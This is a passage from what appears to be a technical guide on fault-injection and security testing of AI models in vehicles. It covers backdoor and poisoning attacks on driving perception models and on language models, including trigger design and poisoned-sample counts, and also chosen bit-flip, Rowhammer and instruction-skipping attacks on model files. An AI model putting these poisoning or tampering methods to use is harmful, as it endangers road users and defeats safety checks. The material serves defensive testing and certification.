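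| Attack | Original conditions | Pre-trained network known to the attacker | Unknown pre-trained network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
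| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Ordinary training practice accounts for part of the drop. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to a more common optimiser and randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, the Convex Polytope attack's success rate fell from 88% to 19%. A retraining test must therefore use the developer's actual training procedure, including the optimiser and any random changes to the images.

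The low rates offer limited reassurance because the benchmark restricts the attacks. All six keep labels that match the visible image and can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. The attacker in BSI's example also changes the label, which makes the association much easier to learn. A developer who buys labels from outside has to test this stronger attack as well.

### Backdoors in driving functions

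*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) deals with backdoors in models that a driving function can use to assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. The attacker poisons part of the training data so that a printed patch makes pedestrians or vehicles disappear from the model's output. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters or knowledge of its architecture.

*BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that predict the next frames of a driving video. The attacker takes eight frames of a real drive and inserts an approaching rider, as part of the trigger, into the first four. The last four stay unchanged and show a clear road. The model learns from these sequences to predict that the rider will vanish, and planning software could then treat the road as clear. A reviewer who looks only at the last four frames would not notice the manipulation.

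Triggers can also fit the scene so well that reviewers overlook them. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to create triggers that blend into the road scene, and tests them both digitally and physically. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success against an object detector rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off above 0.9% (360 images in a set of 40,000), while performance on clean images stayed stable. Because umbrellas are common, such a backdoor could take effect on a rainy day without the attacker being there.

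For each function, the tester has to define what counts as a successful attack. It could be a missed pedestrian within braking distance for object detection, or a deviation large enough to take the car out of its lane for lane detection. *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) also lists battery management among the functions exposed to poisoned training data. There the trigger could be an unusual sequence of voltages, and the attack would succeed if the estimated charge was off by more than a set tolerance.

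### A fraction or a count

In a set of 40,000 images, a fault model that poisons 1% of the images is equivalent to one that poisons 400. If the developer enlarges the set to 400,000 images, 1% becomes 4,000. A larger dataset offers protection if attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data, but not if they need a fixed number of samples.

The strongest evidence that poisoning requires a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and they tested whether the trigger made the trained models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the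 largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 training runs on a language model that can call external software tools. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples created a backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data, and attacks often succeeded from about 1,000. The amount of clean data in these runs varied only by a factor of four, so they are weaker evidence for very large datasets.

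The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies greatly between set-ups. In the adapter experiments, 23 were enough for a success rate above 90%. Testers therefore can't treat 23, 250 or 1,000 as a general safety limit.

The share of poisoned data still matters in some respects. According to *SilentCall*, clean examples keep the backdoor hidden, and if the poisoned examples outnumber them, the model also misbehaves without the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned samples when many of them fall into the same training step.

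In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts at the end of training, counting any prompt where at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4%. These results seem to suggest that the share of poisoned data matters rather than the number of poisoned documents, but the comparison can't separate the two, because in a training set of fixed size a lower share also means fewer poisoned documents. Each result also comes from a single seed.

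It is unclear whether image models follow the same rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1%, varied the size of the dataset and found no consistent trend. Image models often train on each image many times (200 times in the study's from-scratch tests), so a few poisoned images can influence the model repeatedly.

The balance between classes matters too. *RPP* reports a success rate above 95% with 0.3% poisoning in a very unbalanced dataset. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the poisoning rate for some attacks refers only to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If this class has 900 of 40,000 images, a 10% poisoning rate means 90 poisoned images, or about 0.2% of the whole dataset.

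A tester can find out which quantity matters for a particular model with four combinations:

| Training set | 100 poisoned images | 400 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images | 1% | 4% |
| 40,000 images | 0.25% | 1% |

If the attack success rate depends on the number of poisoned examples, it changes from left to right but hardly from top to bottom. If it depends on their share of the training data, the two combinations with 1% give similar results.

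For a deliberate attack, the fault model should specify the number of poisoned images, because poisoning each image takes effort. It should also record the size of the whole training set and of the affected class. For random label errors, it should specify the fraction of wrong labels, because labellers who get 2% of the labels wrong make more mistakes in a larger set. A fraction is also suitable when an attacker controls a supplier that provides 5% of all images.

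A count also makes the screening rate easier to interpret. If a backdoor needs N₀ poisoned samples and the screening finds a share q of them, the attacker has to inject about

N = N₀ / (1 − q)

With N₀ = 100 and q = 90%, the attacker needs 1,000 samples. The formula assumes that the samples that escape screening are as effective as those it removes. An attacker who knows the screening method can choose samples it tends to miss, and then needs fewer.

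### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Testing four kinds of fault at five strengths, with five seeds each, requires 100 training runs, plus five for the clean models. At 45 minutes per run, the average in the 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, this takes a little over three days. If each run takes a week, the 105 runs take two years on the same equipment. Chan and colleagues repeated each configuration 20 times, and their experiments needed 33 days of computing time.

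Testing a smaller model in place of the real one saves the most computation. The results of Souly and colleagues support this approach for one simple backdoor, which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant at every model size tested. In the traffic-sign experiments, however, shallow networks were mostly more resilient than deep ones, so a small substitute could make the real model look safer than it is. Recurrent networks were an exception, since they were also shallow but generally the least resilient.

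Fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned data also takes much less computation than training from scratch, but it can greatly overestimate the risk for models that the developer trains from scratch. In the comparison by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of cases when the attacker knew the pre-trained network, and in 2.3% when training started from scratch. Fine-tuning is the right test for a developer who buys a finished model and adapts it with their own images.

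Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing language model from a saved intermediate state and added poisoned samples to the next few hundred steps. The number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors, but at different speeds, even though they had all started with nearly perfect success rates. A test that stops right after the poisoned samples therefore can't predict whether a backdoor will survive to the end of training.

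Testing before the last training stage can also miss a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts after the first training stage with 0.1% poisoned data, but on 22.5% after the next stage. The tester therefore has to measure attack success after the last stage, on the model that would go into the car.

A sensible plan is to find the most harmful faults using small models or resumed training, then repeat those faults with the full model and the complete training procedure. The tester should also include some apparently harmless faults in the full runs, to check that the first step did not miss anything. For developers who use voting networks, *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method that finds resilient combinations with less training.

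### Finding a backdoor in a delivered model

A successful retraining test shows how well a training process and its screening withstand the kinds of poisoning the tester tried. It doesn't show that a delivered model is clean, because its training data may contain a trigger nobody thought to test for. Developers often can't inspect the training data of a purchased pre-trained model. An attacker could also replace a clean model file with a poisoned one after training, which is an IT security problem.

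To examine the model itself, a tester can search for a trigger. For each possible output t, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model report t on many different clean images:

minimise Σ L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ·|m|

Here L is the loss, x a clean image, p the pattern of the patch and m a mask that determines which pixels the patch covers. The sum runs over the images, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If the patch has to cover at least 12% of the image for 42 of 43 signs, but 2% is enough for "100 km/h", the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor and can print the patch and examine it more closely.

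The search may miss a trigger that isn't a patch, such as a person under an umbrella, or one that works only on stop signs if the program averages over all signs. Finding nothing therefore doesn't prove that the model is clean. Finding a small patch doesn't prove an attack either, because clean models can have similar weaknesses.

A monitor can instead look for the backdoor's effects while the system is running. For tool-calling language models, *SilentCall* reports a series of checks that detected all the attacks, raised false alarms on 1.73% of harmless calls and delayed each call by about half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time, so a driving function would need a much faster check.

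Developers can also try to remove a suspected backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues saw this weaken backdoors, but they say earlier findings are inconclusive about whether backdoors survive later training. Afterwards, testers can only measure whether the triggers they already know still work.

Other defences act during training, so they help only developers who train the model themselves. The method in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* adds a side branch that absorbs the link between trigger and label before the main network learns it. This reduced attack success to nearly 0% in most cases, but accuracy on clean images fell for some attacks when the poisoning rate was very high or very low.

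Fault injection can show how reliable a detection method is. A tester trains 50 models with known backdoors and 50 without, then runs the detector on all of them without revealing which is which. If the detector finds all 50 backdoors, its true miss rate for backdoors of this kind could still be as high as 5.8%, at a confidence level of 95%. The backdoored models should include heavily poisoned ones. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences with 5% poisoned data or less, whereas a malicious supplier who builds the model can poison all the training data.

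## IT security threats to the model and its data path

Data poisoning takes effect during training, but an attacker can also alter the finished model or the data that travel to and from it inside the car. To test the safeguards against this, engineers alter the model or the data at each point along the path and check whether the car detects the change. On a test bench, they can write the altered value directly into storage, memory or a message without breaking into the car, so the test covers the consequences of an attack however the attacker gets in.

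### From storage to output

*AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation by Wallace Ruiz from the testing company DEKRA, lists the parts of an AI component that need protection, including the weights (the parameters that multiply a network's inputs), the code that prepares inputs and processes outputs, the software that runs the model, and the mechanisms for loading and updating it. A test plan could assign faults and safeguards to each of these parts.

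| Point | Injected fault | Safeguard under test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | One changed weight | Checksum, signature |
| Model file and updates | An altered file, or an outdated version | Signature, version check |
| Working memory | Flipped bits while the model runs | Error-correcting memory, repeated checksum |
| Messages from sensor to computer | Altered, repeated or missing messages | Message authentication, time limit |
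| Model output | A sudden jump or a slow drift | Plausibility check |

A checksum is a short number calculated from the data. Suppose a file contains the weights 10, 20 and 30, and its checksum is their sum, 60. If a storage defect turns 20 into 84, the sum becomes 124 and the car rejects the file. But an attacker who can write to the storage can also replace the stored 60 with 124. A digital signature prevents this, because only the manufacturer has the secret key needed to create one, while the car can check it with a public key. The tester should therefore inject the same altered weight twice, once with the old checksum and once with a recalculated one, which only the signature check can catch.

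A valid signature shows who released a file but doesn't show whether the model works well. An outdated model with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the tester also tries to install such a model. A poisoned pre-trained model also passes the signature check if the manufacturer signed it unknowingly. The signature has to cover other files as well as the weights, such as the list of class names. If that list is unprotected, an attacker can swap two entries and make the car report "100 km/h" at every stop sign, even though the weights are intact.

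If the car checks the model's signature only when it loads the model, this check cannot detect later changes to the copy in working memory. A checksum that the car recalculates while driving can partly solve this problem, but the tester has to measure how long detection takes. If one pass over all the weights takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h can travel almost 140 metres with an altered model.

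The sender of a message calculates an authentication code from the content, a secret key and a counter, and the receiver checks the code by repeating the calculation. An attacker without the key has to guess, and a guess at an n-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 17 million for 24 bits. An altered or repeated message should fail this check. The receiver also needs a time limit to detect missing messages. Authentication doesn't help against someone who deceives the sensor from outside the vehicle, because the genuine sensor then sends false data with a valid code.

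A plausibility check compares the model's output with physical limits, earlier outputs or other sensors. The tester injects a large jump, which the check should catch, and a slow drift that stays below the check's limit. In the golden run, without injected faults, the safeguards have to accept genuine updates and messages, even after a restart, when the sender's and receiver's counters may no longer match.

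### One changed bit

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent E and 23 for the fraction F:

value = (−1)ˢ · 2^(E − 127) · (1 + F / 2²³)

A weight of 0.5 has a sign and fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the exponent's highest bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Flipping any other bit does much less damage.

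| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

Even the largest of these weight changes has no effect when the network multiplies the weight by an input of zero, because the product is still zero. With an input of 3, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes "infinity". A range check inside the network can detect this overflow, but not a weight change from 0.5 to −0.5.

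The result also depends on the number format. In a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Some models store weights as 8-bit integers. If one step stands for 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, and flipping the highest bit gives −64, or −0.5. No single flip can change a weight in this format by more than 1. As with the battery model, testers therefore have to use the number format of the car's own computer.

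### Hardware faults in a lane-keeping system

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) examines how flipped bits in a network's weights affect a simulated car. The network, YOLOP, detects lane lines, drivable road and other road users, and a controller uses the lane lines to steer the car towards the centre of its lane. The nine scenarios cover a straight road, a bend and a vehicle cutting in, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

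They worked in two steps to save computing time. First, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights, one weight at a time, and measured how far the detected lane centre moved on three images per scenario. They then simulated a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 worst faults per scenario. The two steps took about 6,650 hours of computing time, while simulating a drive for every fault would have taken at least 264,000 hours.

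With these faults, the car left its lane twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain. Hegde and colleagues put the share of critical failures at 0.2% to 0.9%. They had selected the worst faults in the first step, so this share would be far too high as an estimate for all 7.94 million faults. However, the car drove at only 12 km/h, and they expect that failures could become more frequent at higher speeds. If they flipped the sign bit, which is strictly speaking the most significant bit of a floating-point number, they also left out the more harmful exponent bits.

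The controller compensated for most of the errors. When a vehicle cut in at night, 70% of the selected faults caused large deviations in the steering angle, but the car rarely left its lane. Testing the network alone would not have shown this correction.

Faults in layers 15 to 33 of the network didn't move the lane centre, but some of these layers mainly help detect objects and drivable road. A tester who counted missed pedestrians instead of lane departures might find the same layers highly vulnerable.

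To check the simulation, the researchers ran ten of the faults on an Nvidia computer board connected to the simulator. The five severe faults caused two lane departures and the five mild ones caused none, as in the pure simulation. This result is encouraging, but ten faults are a small sample.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Cosmic radiation hits memory cells at random, whereas an attacker can look for the most harmful bits. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They tested an older version of the driver-assistance software openpilot in the CARLA simulator, changing two bits in its network's weights per run.

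To choose which bits to flip, a program ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path. It then searched the top 100 weights for bits that would cause a particular error when flipped, such as unintended acceleration. A second program could delay the fault until the car was in a vulnerable situation, for example close to the vehicle ahead. The 400 runs with chosen bits and timing covered four traffic scenarios and five types of error.

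| Bits | Timing | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 21.5% | 59.0% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 24.5% | 61.0% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, although the "random" times already fell when the car was moving fast and close to other traffic. However, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the search, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, while the search could also choose exponent bits. A fairer comparison would draw random flips from all the bits.

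Random tests can easily miss what an attacker would find. According to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, a modern driver-assistance system has over 53 billion possible locations for a double flip. Suppose one in a million is dangerous. A tester who tries 10,000 random locations then has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous ones, but an attacker has over 53,000 to choose from.

A developer can estimate the risk of natural flips from how often they occur. An attack has no such frequency, so the tester has to find out how much harm the worst flips can do and whether a safeguard stops them.

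Zhao and colleagues used double bit flips because common error-correcting memory repairs only single ones. But two flips go unrepaired only if they fall within the same protected block, and the memory then normally reports an error. Testers should therefore leave error correction on and count reported errors as flagged, not as silent failures.

### Memory disturbance in graphics processors

Attackers can flip bits in memory they have no permission to change. Very frequent access to one row of memory cells can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, first showed this on a separate graphics card, the type of hardware that runs many AI models. They examined four memory banks of an Nvidia A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off and found eight bits they could flip.

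They used four of these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and either one cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and changed the accuracy of all five models by less than 0.1 percentage points. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough for an average loss of over 99% of the original accuracy.

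The experiment doesn't show how vulnerable cars are. The attacker had to run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share hardware. In a car, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the driving computer. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on two other Nvidia processors, and none of their eight flips hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. Driving computers may also use a different type of memory, such as the low-power memory on the board in the lane-keeping tests. This isn't necessarily safer, because earlier research cited in *GPUHammer* found that bits in some low-power memory flip after fewer accesses than on the A6000.

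Error correction stopped the attack but slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) described a stronger version that can flip several bits in the same protected block, so error correction alone is no longer enough on the cards tested. Testers should inject multiple bit flips as well as single ones and check whether the car reaches a safe state when the memory reports an error it can't repair.

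### When "fault injection" means an attack

Security engineers also use "fault injection" for an attack on a running chip. Van Gimst's presentation on car security, *Fault Injection*, describes it as manipulating a chip's normal operating environment to change how its software runs. The attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage or the clock signal, or exposes the chip to an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. The chip may then flip a bit, fail to read or write a value, or skip an instruction.

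A skipped instruction can defeat an otherwise sound safeguard. For example, a car may compare the signature of a model file with the expected result and jump to an error routine if they differ. If the chip skips that jump, the car loads an altered model even though nobody has broken the signature.

Software testers can reproduce this consequence without special equipment. They disable the jump in a test version, load an altered model and see whether a second, independent check still rejects it. This doesn't show how easily someone could disturb the actual chip, which a specialised laboratory would have to test. Van Gimst names two certification schemes, PSA Certified and SESIP, whose third level includes tests with voltage, clock and electromagnetic disturbances. A supplier who claims "fault injection testing" may mean tests of this kind or the safety tests in ISO 26262, so the developer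 should ask which.

Wallace Ruiz suggests using SESIP for AI components too. Evaluators would treat the model, its surrounding code and its update mechanism as one product. He acknowledges that the scheme still lacks requirements for retraining and a catalogue of attack methods for AI.

### Selecting threats with TARA

No developer can test every conceivable attack. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore includes a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which a developer might apply to a sign-recognition model as follows:

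1. The developer lists what needs protection, such as the integrity of the weights, and the harm that could follow, such as a car driving past a stop sign.
2. For each threat, the developer rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy.
3. The developer traces the paths an attacker could take, for example through the update server or a workshop connection.
4. Each path receives a feasibility rating. One way to determine it considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need.
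5. The developer combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the exact calculation to the developer. One possible formula is

risk = 1 + I · F

where the impact I and the feasibility F each take the value 0, 1, 1.5 or 2. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
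|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model through the update channel | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Repeated camera messages | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flipped bits in the driving computer's memory | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The altered update comes first in the test plan. The tester uses its attack path to decide where to inject the fault, tests the planned countermeasure, and bases the acceptance criterion partly on the possible harm.

The last row shows a weakness of this formula. A threat with the highest impact gets the lowest risk value because the attack seems almost impossible, so it may be left out of the test plan. The feasibility rating can quickly become outdated. Before 2025, a developer could have argued that nobody had demonstrated such flips on a separate graphics card. Until 2026, the developer could still have argued that error correction stopped them. If the feasibility rises from 0 to 1, the risk rises from 1 to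 3. A sensible test plan therefore includes some severe threats with low feasibility ratings, and the developer revises the ratings when new research appears.

Suppliers often lack the information for a good threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*, note that the complete vehicle architecture often remains undisclosed and that companies don't share TARA details uniformly. A company that supplies only the recognition model may not know whether another sensor would catch the model's errors, in which case it can't reliably rate their impact.

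### What UN Regulation 155 demands

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, carmakers need approval under it before selling a new type of vehicle. According to Oberti and colleagues, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly produced vehicles since July 2024. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation's requirements as closely matching those of ISO/SAE 21434. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates, which would include a new model file.

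*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements for the manufacturer and the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production ends. An authority certifies this system for at most three years. The manufacturer must also keep its risk assessment current and monitor vehicles for attacks after they are registered.

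For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, including risks from suppliers, and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. The authority reviews the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are in place. It tests only a sample of these measures, mainly those against risks the manufacturer rated as high. The authority is therefore less likely to test for a threat that the manufacturer has underrated.

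The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. UNECE's approval requirements don't specify how many faults to inject or a maximum silent-failure rate. Authorities must tell each other which methods and minimum performance levels they use, to make their decisions more consistent. The manufacturer still has to propose and defend the tests for the AI model in a car.

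### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against data poisoning, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. These measures should prevent and detect attacks and deal with their consequences. Article 15(5) contains no test procedure or pass mark.

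This article doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, under Article 2(2), AI systems covered by EU vehicle approval law are regulated mainly by that law. EU lawmakers are to add the requirements for high-risk systems to the vehicle rules, adapted to the industry. In March 2025, Taylor Wessing reported that no drafts of such rules were available yet. AI systems outside the scope of vehicle approval law still have to be assessed under the AI Act.

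The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, Article 15(5) will not directly bind type-approved cars. Carmakers have to follow the article only when vehicle law adopts its content, but they can already use its list of attacks to check a TARA for gaps.

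## What test coverage means for a learned model

UN Regulation 155 requires sufficient testing but specifies no number of tests. For conventional software, developers usually justify the amount of testing by test coverage, the share of a defined set of items that their tests have exercised. For a learned model, choosing that set is hard. Lines of code are easy to count but nearly useless for this purpose, so researchers have proposed counting neurons, faults or driving situations. Testers can also estimate a failure rate from a random sample of runs.

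### Statements, branches and conditions

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists three measures of structural coverage for software units. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of decision branches they execute. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. ISO highly recommends it only at ASIL D.

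Suppose that the brake controller switches to the hydraulic circuit if the two stored pressures differ or if the memory reports an error.

| Test | Pressures differ | Memory reports an error | Controller switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together cover both branches. MC/DC also requires test 3, which shows that an error report is enough to trigger the switch. If the programmer mistyped the second condition, the controller could pass the first two tests and fail the third.

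The code that runs a neural network has few such decisions. It consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, and every image passes through the same loops. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of the Python code for each of 15 networks, which were built for five tasks, including steering a car. An untrained network with random weights would also reach 100% line coverage, because it runs the same code. Structural coverage is still useful for the conventional code around the model, such as the routine that resizes images.

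### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is a unit that calculates one number from the outputs of the layer before it. It counts as covered if this number, scaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer, exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and 2.5% to 3.9% in the driving networks. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with six neurons, where coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

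There is some evidence that neuron coverage reflects the variety of the test inputs. In one digit-recognition network, each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had 46. A test set with a single kind of traffic sign would therefore probably leave many neurons uncovered.

Full neuron coverage is not enough to approve a steering function, because it is too easy to reach. *DeepXplore*'s search program started with 12 images and covered all the neurons in each driving network in 10 to 12 seconds. This excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

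Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether test sets with higher neuron coverage find more defects. They modified two methods of generating adversarial examples, including PGD, to also activate more neurons. They used these to generate 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images.

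A "defect" in that study is a successful attack, so the results don't show how neuron coverage relates to failures caused by rain or dirt. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, but they don't call the measure useless. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the search for adversarial examples probably found the failures in earlier studies with more favourable results, and the high coverage contributed little.

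Newer measures try to describe the neurons' outputs more precisely. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the leading ones, Neural Coverage (NLC), which rises with the variance of the neurons' outputs and with the correlations between them. The paper argues that additional tests must not lower any coverage measure, that the order of the tests must not matter, and that the measure needs a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

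NLC has none of these properties. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's developers therefore proposed ignoring tests that lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the tester starts with ±10, but 62.5 if they start with ±5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

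Simple neuron coverage has all three properties but still doesn't predict failures well. Researchers are still looking for better measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many proposed since 2017, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well neuron coverage criteria work for testing language models. For now, a tester can use neuron coverage to notice that a test set is too uniform, but a high value is not a reason to stop testing.

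### Coverage of the fault model

Testers can also count the faults they inject. They divide the type, place, strength and duration in the fault model into classes, and each combination of classes forms a cell:

fault-model coverage = cells tested / cells in the fault model

For a camera, the fault model might include mud, scratches and condensation, at the centre or edge of the image, in four strengths, for one second or for the whole approach to a sign. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations. A tester who has injected only the faults that last the whole approach has covered 24 of them, or 50%. The tester can also tell from the untested combinations exactly which tests are missing, which is not possible with neuron coverage.

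The weakness of this measure is that it depends on which faults the developer lists. The battery experiment by Skoglund and colleagues covered all 372 stuck bits in its fault model, but no offsets. If the fault model had also contained 372 offsets, the same experiment would have covered only 50%. A developer can therefore raise the coverage by deleting faults from the list, so the percentage is meaningful only if the developer justifies the list.

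A test can miss the most serious failures if it injects faults into only some parts of a system. *FaultGene* reports an experiment that flipped one, three or five bits in different parts of a driving system. Flips in the control software, which operates the steering and brakes, reduced the share of successful drives the most. Flips in the planning software had a moderate effect, and those in perception generally did the least harm. A fault model limited to perception would therefore have left out the most vulnerable part of this system. This ranking applies to flipped bits and could be different for dirty lenses or false lidar points.

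Language models can help compile the list of faults. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, 2025) used them to derive the type, location and timing of faults from written safety requirements. The models reached an F1 score of 97.5% for generating test cases and 88% for classifying the requirements. The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. These are good scores, but a fault that cannot be inferred from the requirements could still be missing from the list.

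Fault-model coverage also treats all cells equally, whereas diagnostic coverage weights hardware faults by their failure rates. If a class is wide, a single test can miss failures elsewhere in it. For example, if "medium mud" means that mud covers 10% to 30% of the image, a model may pass a test at 12% and fail at 25%. The tester should therefore run several tests near the strength at which the model begins to fail, even though they don't increase coverage.

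### Coverage of situations

The same mud may be harmless by day but hide a sign at night, so situation coverage counts the conditions in which the tester has tried the system. These conditions come from the system's operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply this idea to damaged camera images. Their position paper contains a method but no experiments, and the expert advice in it is only illustrative. The method has three stages:

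1. Experts list the factors that can degrade the image and give each one a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or severe enough to impair object detection.
2. The developer combines these states in a grid and removes impossible combinations.
3. Each remaining row becomes part of a safety requirement. For example, the model must locate pedestrians on or near a crossing correctly from 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1.

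Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors in five groups.

| Group | Examples | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misalignment, lens purity | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibration | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Windscreen distortion, power supply | 24 |

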